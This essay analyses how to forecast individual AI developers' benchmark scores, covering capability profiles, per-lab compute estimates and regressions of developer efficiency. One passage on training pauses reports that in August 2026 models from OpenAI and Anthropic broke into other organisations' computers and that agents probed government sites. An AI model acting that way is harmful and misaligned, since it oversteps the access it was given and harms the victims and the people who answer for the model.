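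So a model that is ahead of its time on one test is usually ahead on the others. This suggests that developers can differ in overall capability, not only in their profiles. However, some of the differences in Krakauer's data are between very different kinds of model. On his scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scores 58, while Meta's much smaller Llama 2 70B Chat, which came out a few months later, scores 0. A similar result for competing flagship models would be more useful for forecasting the leading developers.

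*One Capability or Many?* (2026) also subtracts the effect of release dates before looking for shared factors. It warns that a public leaderboard contains only the models that companies chose to submit. If companies tend to hold back models with an obvious weakness, developers' profiles will look more alike than they are.

### One ability or many investments

A general component that remains after this correction still has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can only raise that ability, which improves its model at everything. If the contingent explanation is right, coding, mathematics and vision are separate abilities that require separate work. They rise together because customers want all of them and developers fund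 the work.

Psychologists have disagreed about a similar question for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. As Krakauer recounts, critics replied that the same correlations would appear if the tests drew on overlapping sets of many smaller abilities. We can't tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right, and Epoch likewise expects benchmark scores to look much the same in either case.

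The difference matters when a developer changes its priorities. Suppose a company known for coding announces that it will now focus on mathematics. In the deep world, a forecaster should barely adjust her predictions for individual benchmarks. The company's past overall lead or deficit is still the most useful part of its record, and the announcement is relevant only if it affects how quickly the company's general ability grows.

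In the contingent world, where improvements in one area do not automatically bring improvements elsewhere, the forecaster should expect the company to gain on the industry trend in mathematics and lose ground in coding. Its past lead in coding would become a poor guide just when people most wanted a forecast. News about the data it was buying or the products it was planning might be more informative than its past scores. Its budget would also matter more for its overall level, because it would have to fund progress in each area separately.

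Past AI systems include examples of both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the second component is small, and a strong general ability combined with a few separately trained skills would also produce it.

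Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract the most attention, so the benchmarks people notice are not a fair sample.

### Is one dimension enough?

Krakauer thinks the general dimension has weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation on his five tests among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the following six months. Each group covers a short period, so release dates can't explain much of the fall. He attributes it to developers beginning to specialise.

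That is plausible, but seven models is a very small sample. In random tables of this size, the first component exceeds 58% of the variation about one time in twenty, so the share is a rough measurement. In both periods, parallel analysis confirmed a first component but not a second. For the newest group, released from September 2024 onwards, Krakauer had complete scores for only four models on four tests, too few for parallel analysis.

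He also found that most pairs of tests were negatively correlated once he removed the first component, and he interpreted this as a trade-off between skills. The average correlation was −0.24, but the method itself produces a figure close to that. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so it is close to their average, and what remains of each model's scores must roughly sum to zero. Five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The two correlations that remained positive, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

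A second challenge is that "general capability" may largely be a measure of model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, analysed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. It used factor analysis, which is similar to PCA but allows for measurement error in each task. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then built a version in which size influences several separate capabilities. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns concluded that the single dominant factor had been an illusion.

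The thesis's other results support a weaker conclusion. The new version also replaced raw percentages with log-odds adjusted for lucky guesses. A comparison version that used log-odds but left out size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The new version had smaller average errors than a PCA-based method on held-out tasks, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Open models range from tiny to very large, so size probably explains more of the variation among them than it would among competing flagships.

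A Bayesian version of the ECI from August 2026 estimates each model's ability in four areas: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes people. A single scale could not fit both people and models, because most people easily solve visual puzzles that many models fail but can only guess at graduate science questions that models answer well. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores better than a one-ability version did.

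However, its table was only 6% full, and repeated runs found different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions. One was that each new model in a family, such as the GPT flagships, tends to improve on the one before. Because the method partly assumes that a developer's earlier models predict its later ones, the results cannot be used as evidence that they do. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently.

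Other datasets suggest that one or two dimensions are enough for most purposes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and hid some of the scores. They recovered the hidden scores most accurately when they described each model with two numbers. The median error was 4.6 percentage points.

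In another test, on 27 newly released models, the method was fitted only to older models. Given five of a new model's scores, it predicted the others with a median error of 4.8 points. This is useful just after a release, when a few results are already public. Before the release, a forecaster has no scores for the new model and must guess its general level and its leaning from other evidence, such as the developer's earlier models.

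### Coding against science at ten labs

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, comes closest to measuring these leanings developer by developer. It is a small study by a single author, covering 34 models from ten labs, and it uses only two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for science. Amin fitted one line to all the models:

predicted science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

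The correlation between coding and science scores was 0.72, so models that are good at coding are usually good at science too. A model's residual is its actual science score minus the score the fitted line predicts from its coding score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on coding, for which the line predicts 87.9% on science. It scored 91.3%, so its residual is about +3.5 points, which means it did slightly better on science than its coding score predicts.

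Amin averaged each lab's residuals over a core set of models with better-verified scores. In a separate check, Amin fitted the line without one lab's models and used it to predict that lab's science scores. The table shows the four labs with at least three core models.

| Lab | Core models | Average residual | Lowest and highest | Average error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | +5.5 | +4.0 and +6.6 | 7.3 |
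| OpenAI | 5 | +3.1 | −1.8 and +8.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | +1.9 | −4.7 and +8.0 | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 7 | −6.9 | −13.1 and +3.5 | 12.4 |

On average, a Google model scored about 12 points higher on science than an Anthropic model with the same coding score. This agrees with Epoch's view that Anthropic concentrates on programming and computer tasks. But models from the same lab differ widely, and only Google looks consistent. Google's consistency also depends on which models are included. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is outside the core set, has a residual of −12.1, and including it would lower Google's average to about +2.

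Amin describes Anthropic as swinging towards coding and then recovering, but the same residuals could simply reflect a difference between its large and small models. The three recent Opus models, the largest in the range, have residuals of −0.9, +3.5 and +2.9. Every Sonnet and Haiku model in the study has a lower residual, and most are below −10. Ho and colleagues also caution that a lab may design its models for different purposes.

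The residuals also depend on test settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a residual of −1.8 at its standard setting and +6.0 when it spends more computation on each answer. Amin took the scores from company announcements and leaderboards rather than running the tests, so some of the apparent swings may come from differences in how companies ran the tests. DeepSeek's swing of almost 16 points, from +11.2 to −4.7, deserves particular caution. It starts with DeepSeek-V2.5, whose coding score of 16.8% is half that of the next-lowest model, and a straight line is least reliable at the edge of the data.

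The errors of 6.5 to 12.4 points measure how far off a forecaster might be if she knew a model's coding score but nothing about its developer's habits. They do not measure how much knowing those habits would help. Amin suggests adding a lab's average residual to the prediction for its next model, but never tests whether this improves the prediction. The method also needs the new model's coding score, so it could not have produced a forecast before the release.

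The study lists five models from April 2026 that Amin did not use to fit the line, and they allow a very rough check. GLM-5.1 has the same scores as its predecessor in Amin's data, so it is best left out. For Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, adding the lab's earlier average would have reduced the prediction error by one or two points. For Claude Opus 4.7, it would have increased the error from 2.9 points to 9.8. Over the four models, the typical error would have doubled from 2.5 to 5.0 points.

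That result depends on one model, so it doesn't prove that past residuals are useless. If the forecaster had averaged the residuals of only the two earlier Opus models, her error for Opus 4.7 would have been 1.6 points. But the right comparison is easy to choose afterwards, so a fair test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to many releases.

### Whether profiles last

There are economic reasons to expect that competition won't remove all of the developers' leanings toward particular skills. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as players in a game who each divide their investment among several skills to try to beat their rivals in head-to-head comparisons. Investment costs money and has diminishing returns.

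In one of their examples, two developers compete on two equally important skills, and each gets four times as much improvement from a given investment in its own specialty as its rival would. It is then stable for each to invest only in its specialty, because the returns from copying the other are too low. In another example, two developers have very different strengths but end up with almost identical profiles, because the leaderboard gives one skill nearly twice the weight of the other and both developers pursue that skill. A lasting advantage therefore requires both a difference in expertise and incentives that make it worthwhile to keep using that expertise.

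The game is heavily simplified, but Raman and colleagues also examined real data from LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors, yet kept some of their particular advantages. In terms of the earlier forecasting model, this suggests that a developer's leaning in one category partly persists.

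Knowing which company developed a model may thus be more useful for predicting its score on a particular benchmark than its overall level. Suppose a company's models reliably score 6 points above their own general level on coding tests and 6 points below it on visual tests. Knowing this would improve a forecast for either kind of test, but not for an index that weighted the two equally, because the differences would cancel. If coding tests made up two-thirds of the index, the company would appear to be 2 points ahead overall, and it would lose that lead if the index switched to equal weights.

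## Compute as a difference between developers

A company's overall level, unlike its profile of strengths, may depend mainly on how much compute it can get. That possibility leads to a tempting argument against making forecasts for single developers:

1. Training compute explains most of the progress at the frontier.
2. The growth of training compute is an industry trend.
3. Therefore, a forecast for one developer adds nothing to a forecast of the industry trend.

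*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute, which supports the claim about the frontier. But the claim that compute growth is an industry trend can be true of the industry as a whole while individual developers have much more or much less compute than the trend implies. Even if every developer got the same performance from the same amount of compute, predicting one developer's performance would still require knowing how much compute it has.

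### One law, different inputs

Suppose two developers follow the scaling law introduced earlier, C = k × ln(F) + b, with the same k and the same b. Subtracting one capability from the other leaves

C₁ − C₂ = k × ln(F₁ / F₂)

The gap between two companies' scores depends only on the ratio of their compute, because the shared algorithms term, b, cancels. If one company starts with more compute and both triple their compute every year, that ratio stays the same and the gap between their scores never closes.

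Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Suppose the industry trend implies a score of 70% for a new model, which is a log-odds of 0.85, but its developer has only a third of the compute that the trend assumes. The logarithm of 3 to base 10 is 0.48, so the model's log-odds fall by 0.79 × 0.48, or 0.38, to 0.47, which is a score of about 62%. A forecast based only on the trend would be about eight points too high, even though the scaling law held exactly.

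Where the trend implies a score of 90%, the same shortfall lowers it by only four points, because scores flatten near the top. On the ECI, a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 points, so a developer with a third of the expected compute would score about 4 points lower, which is equivalent to almost four months of industry progress.

There is a little evidence that the same relationship between compute and scores holds across developers. In the newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted this relationship to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, using the compute spent on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. tmychow then used the fit to predict how far OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, should surpass GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted, so in this one comparison a relationship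 estimated from Meta's models worked for OpenAI's.

If the ratio between two developers' compute stays constant, so does the gap between their scores. A forecaster can see that gap in their past results without compute figures, so the figures add information mainly when the ratio is about to change.

### What outsiders know about each developer's compute

No leading developer publishes a full account of its compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that five developers used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's maximum speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that uses 9 ECI points per tenfold difference in compute and assumes that all five developers devote the same share of their chips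 to training.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | ECI gap to OpenAI implied by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | −0.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | −1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | −2.2 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | −4.1 |

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in its intervals. Epoch considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute, but the two companies' intervals overlap. If the errors are independent, there is roughly a one-in-twelve chance that Anthropic had more compute.

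OpenAI's figure is among the better supported because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into a number of chips using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives nearly the same result for the end of 2025 (1.64 million). For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000 instead of 384,000, almost a third more.

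Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate. Its power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. This would put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's and Google's own designs. The implied ECI gap is 1.2 points using the power ratio and 3.4 points using the spending ratio.

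The number of chips a developer owns is a poor guide to how much compute it can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and advertising and recommendation systems use part of the rest. Epoch AI therefore could not say whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

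Chips can also move from one competitor to another. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed since December, this contract would have widened the ECI gap implied by the two companies' compute from 2.6 points to 6.1. xAI was also planning a large expansion of its other main site, Colossus 2, so the real change was probably smaller. Still, news of such a contract can improve a developer forecast, because the companies' past scores could not have reflected it.

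### Plans, and a rough test

Developers have to order capacity long before they use it, so their compute is unusually easy to predict. Anthropic buys its capacity 12–18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Borrowing can give an even earlier signal. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan.

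Developers appear to be increasing their compute at different rates, judging by the available plans and accounts. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. OpenAI also planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so if compute grew in line with spending, Anthropic would gain only about one ECI point a year on OpenAI.

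The models that OpenAI, Meta and xAI released on 8 and 9 July 2026 allow a rough test. Epoch AI had published approximate versions of most of the compute estimates in May, so a forecaster could have used similar figures. OpenAI's best new model scored 6.8 points above Meta's and 7.2 above xAI's. A forecast based on the gaps in the table would have been wrong by 4.6 and 3.1 points, compared with 6.8 and 7.2 for a forecast of no gaps.

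For Anthropic, the same method would have made the forecast worse. In Epoch's data from 1 September, Anthropic's best model was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best, but compute implied it would be 1.5 points behind, an error of 2.3 points. Three comparisons that all involve OpenAI can't establish a rule, but they suggest that compute helps identify which developers are far behind but not which of the leaders will be ahead.

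### From a fleet of chips to a training run

Only a minority of a developer's compute goes into the final training run of its next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final training runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

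These shares matter as much as the size of the fleet. A company that raises the share spent on final runs from 10% to 20% doubles the compute in those runs with the same chips. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling compute adds 2.7 points, more than the gap that compute implies between OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares are rough because they measure spending rather than operations. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations.

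How a developer splits its compute between serving users and everything else can change within a year. Anthropic's total compute bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the part for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold over the same period, because serving customers fell from at most 44% of the bill to at most 27%. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can see its fleet growing but can't tell how much of the growth will go to the next model.

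Outsiders may know the size of a training run only roughly, even after the model is released. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and a run of 90 to 165 days. If the two uncertainties are independent, the number of chip-days is uncertain by a factor of about three, which is as large as the shortfall in the worked example. Mertens and colleagues used a much higher outside estimate, 10²⁷·⁶ operations. Even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at their maximum 8-bit speed would have completed only about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations, or 70% of that estimate.

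### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a difficult case for predicting scores from training compute. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

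Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training, the stages after pre-training that improve a model's answers and its ability to carry out tasks. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

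OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments and more suitable training data, and it faced pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in programming. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

A forecaster who extended OpenAI's own compute history would have expected far too large a training run for GPT-5. If she had known the true figure, she might have made a worse mistake and predicted a lower score than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 set a new record, and its ECI of 150 is within half a point of the frontier line that Epoch has since fitted. The match is partly because GPT-5 is one of the models used to fit the line. Even so, the industry trend was a better guide here than OpenAI's training compute. Anyone who expected GPT-5 to stay on trend because of a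 larger training run would have been right about the score, but the progress did not come from a larger run.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company put more compute into developing new models even as its final training run shrank. Total research compute may be a steadier predictor than the size of one run, though one case is not enough to tell how much steadier.

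### Compute for reinforcement learning and for answering

Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Adding this compute to pre-training compute gives a misleading total when the two have different returns. In Epoch AI's illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with older methods achieve as much as $20 million and $2 million with newer methods. The total falls by a factor of nine. If the older combination scored 70%, the slope of 0.79 would predict 52% for the newer combination, although the illustration assumes that both perform equally well.

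The distortion was probably greatest while reinforcement learning still used little compute. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took only 1–30% as much compute as training the models they started from. It cites an estimate that this compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, after which further increases would take as much compute as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. Total training compute could then become informative again, if developers split it similarly between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

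The compute a model uses to answer questions causes a more lasting problem. A reasoning model usually scores higher when it is allowed to write a longer chain of steps, even if its training is unchanged. Amin's results for GPT-5.4, for instance, depended on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data did not capture this compute. When they included these models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

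A forecaster who uses compute should specify the setting at which she will judge the model, and should consider inputs other than the size of the training run. Developers also decide what counts as training. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

### When a developer stops training

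A developer can also have the chips and choose not to train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in August 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models with tools. It would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026).

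Estimates of capacity don't reflect such pauses, because the developer still has the chips. However, short pauses have little effect on a forecast. If a two-week pause delays a model by two weeks, the developer's score on any given date is about half a point lower at the industry's current pace, which is too small a difference for the ECI to measure reliably. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September, scored 166 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, within a point of the frontier line for that date.

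A three-month delay would lower a developer's result by 3.5 points, but the forecaster would have to anticipate it. If she gives the delay a 20% chance, her average forecast falls by only 0.7 points. She should extend the lower end of her range much more than that, because the developer would lose the full 3.5 points if the delay happened. Once a company announces a long pause, she should make more than a small adjustment, particularly when predicting the company's rank.

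Whether a pause changes the ranking depends on who else pauses. Equal delays at OpenAI and Anthropic would lower both companies' scores without changing the gap between them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing as ruling out a slowdown without the rest of the industry. If that reading is right, a long, deliberate slowdown at Anthropic would probably be part of a change in the industry trend, whereas an emergency stop after an incident could still affect one developer alone.

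## Differences in efficiency between developers

Two developers can use the same amount of training compute and still get different scores, because one has better data, better algorithms or more experienced engineers. In the scaling law C = k × ln(F) + b, the more efficient developer has a higher b. A forecaster can add this advantage to her prediction for the developer's next model only if the advantage lasts.

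### A regression with a term for each developer

Mertens and colleagues looked for lasting advantages of this kind, which they call "secret sauce", in 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected each model's MMLU-Pro score for lucky guesses, converted it to log-odds and fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

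The period effect is the same for all models from the same nine to twelve months and captures industry-wide gains in efficiency. The developer effect is the same for all of one developer's models. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the researchers sorted the other developers into three groups by the average compute of their models. The effect for the group with the least compute is set to zero. The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, including specialisation and luck.

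To estimate compute, the researchers assumed six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Many of the models are adapted from others, and the researchers gave each adapted model the same compute estimate as its base model. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores, 770 models are derived from only 211 base models, so the data contain far fewer independent training runs than models. For 16 models, including important proprietary ones, the researchers used an outside website's estimates.

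### Turning an effect into a compute factor

An effect in log-odds is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into a compute factor, the multiple of training compute that would raise the score by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. Setting this equal to the developer effect and solving for M gives

M = 10^(developer effect / 0.789)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a compute factor of 10^(0.282 / 0.789), or 2.3, which means that a typical small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek to get the same score. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a factor of about 60. Because the formula is exponential, Microsoft's factor is 26 times as large as DeepSeek's, though its effect is only five times as large. The same conversion works for the period effects. The last period's effect of 0.692 means that a developer in early 2023 would have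 needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024.

The table shows the formula's results for seven developers. Its last column comes from a separate regression, which used only the 61 larger models from the major developers and gave a slope of 0.467 instead of 0.789.

| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Compute factor relative to small developers | Relative to Meta | Relative to Meta, larger models only |
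|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60.5 | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |

Microsoft appears almost six times as efficient as OpenAI in the full sample, but OpenAI appears about three times as efficient as Microsoft among larger models. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers who concentrate on small models are more efficient, perhaps because they can repeat small experiments many times. An efficiency estimate that comes mainly from small models may therefore be unreliable for predicting a developer's flagship model.

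OpenAI's advantage over Meta also grows from 2.2-fold to 31-fold. Part of the increase comes from the conversion, because a lower slope turns the same effect into a larger multiple of compute. The rest may be due to limited data. The second regression has only about six models per developer, and if the developers with the highest scores also used the most compute, the effect of the developer is hard to separate from the effect of compute. The error ranges around the leading developers' effects are wide even in the full sample.

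The lower slope matters for compute forecasts too. In the earlier example of a developer with a third of the expected compute, it would reduce the shortfall on MMLU-Pro from eight points to five.

### How much of the variation belongs to the developer

When a developer has both efficient methods and many chips, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to its high scores. To separate the contributions, Mertens and colleagues used Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it.

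Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. If compute is counted first, it contributes 40 percentage points and the developer adds 10. If the developer is counted first, it contributes 30 points and compute adds 20. Shapley decomposition averages over the possible orders, so compute gets 30 points and the developer gets 20. The study has a third factor, the period, so there are six possible orders.

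Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and the period for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%. The developer's share was at most 16%, because the developer and the period together explained 19%, and the period explained at least 3% in every sample. The developer's share rose substantially only when the researchers split these 122 models by size into two halves, reaching 34% in one of them. Models within each half differ less in compute, so compute explains less of the variation, and the developer's higher share is not evidence of larger differences between developers.

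Even 14% may overstate how much knowing the developer helps a forecaster. If she already knows a model's compute and release date, the relevant measure is how much the developer's identity adds after accounting for both. In the invented example, it adds 10 points, half of its Shapley share.

### Compute at the top of the table

Mertens and colleagues also compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3, and model-specific effects subtracted 1.3.

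The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on the level of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if that level is about 10¹⁸ operations, almost a million times less than Llama 2 used. Starting from 10²¹ operations would lower the shares to 62% and 84%. Compute's contribution of 2.9 to the gain between the two models does not depend on the starting point, so it is the more reliable result.

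The result also concerns two models from different years with very different budgets. When two developers release flagships in the same month, one may have three times as much compute as the other, which corresponds to a difference of 0.38 in log-odds at the full-sample slope. The developer effects of xAI and Meta, the highest and lowest among the five leading American developers, differ by 0.36. Efficiency could therefore matter as much as compute when forecasting the ranking, even though compute explains nearly all of the frontier's rise over two years.

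Any error in a model's compute estimate produces an equally large error in its apparent efficiency, as GPT-4.5's model effect shows. Given OpenAI's average efficiency and a doubtful compute estimate of 10²⁷·⁶ operations, the equation predicts a score of 90%, about five points above the actual score. GPT-4.5 therefore looks only a quarter as efficient as OpenAI's usual model. If it actually used 10²⁷ operations, the shortfall disappears.

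### One developer, very different models

Forecasting from a developer's name is difficult mainly because models from the same company differ so much in compute efficiency. Among the ten major developers, after accounting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of the model effects was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th percentile.

A 41-fold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of 0.789 × log₁₀(41), or 1.27, in log-odds. Suppose a forecaster knows a model's compute, period and developer exactly, and the equation predicts a score of 70%. If the model effects are symmetric, eight out of ten such models would score between about 55% and 82%.

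If the model effects follow a bell curve, perfect knowledge of the developer effects of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would reduce the typical forecast error by only 3%. The typical size of a model effect is then about 0.50, and the five developer effects typically lie 0.13 from their average, so ignoring the differences between these developers gives a typical error of √(0.50² + 0.13²), or about 0.51. Across all ten major developers, the reduction would be 18%, mainly because Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepSeek are far from the average. With the effects from the larger models, the reduction for the five leaders would be about 13%.

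These figures probably understate how predictable flagships are. The 41-fold range includes small and specialised models, and a forecaster usually knows whether the next release will be a general-purpose flagship. The model effects may also contain a predictable trend. If a developer became steadily more efficient, its early models would have negative effects and its recent ones positive effects, and a forecaster could extend that pattern. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer to estimate such changes.

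### Mathematics and other checks

The researchers repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Compute still mattered most at the frontier, although its share fell slightly, from 75% in the first period to 73% in the last. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the model effects grew to 186-fold. Developer effects also contributed somewhat more to progress than they did on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers trained specifically for mathematics. If so, part of the apparent difference in efficiency would reflect developers' priorities, which they can change.

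They also removed the 16 models whose compute came from outside estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then replaced GPT-4.5 as the best recent model, and compute still contributed the most to the frontier's rise. The exact size of each contribution is doubtful, because the published contributions add up to 1.2 in log-odds while the scores rose by 1.8.

The other checks changed the form of the equation. The researchers tried two asymmetric alternatives to log-odds and replaced the three periods with quarters or a smooth curve over time. The developer effects stayed similar. They also let the slope for compute vary by period and found no statistically significant change.

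All these checks used the same models for fitting and evaluation. They make it more credible that developers differed in efficiency between 2022 and 2025, but a forecaster needs to know whether the differences predict scores that were not used to fit the equation.

### Observational scaling laws and Sloth

Researchers traditionally estimated a scaling law by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of existing models instead. Their method first reduces many benchmark scores to a few principal components. It then relates these components to training compute within each family of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Finally, it converts the components into a score on the benchmark of interest.

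Ruan and colleagues gave each model family its own starting level and slope, but most families have only three to five models, too few to estimate both well. In their experiments, they therefore assumed that a large model already had scores on some benchmarks and predicted its scores on others, which doesn't help a forecaster before the model is released.

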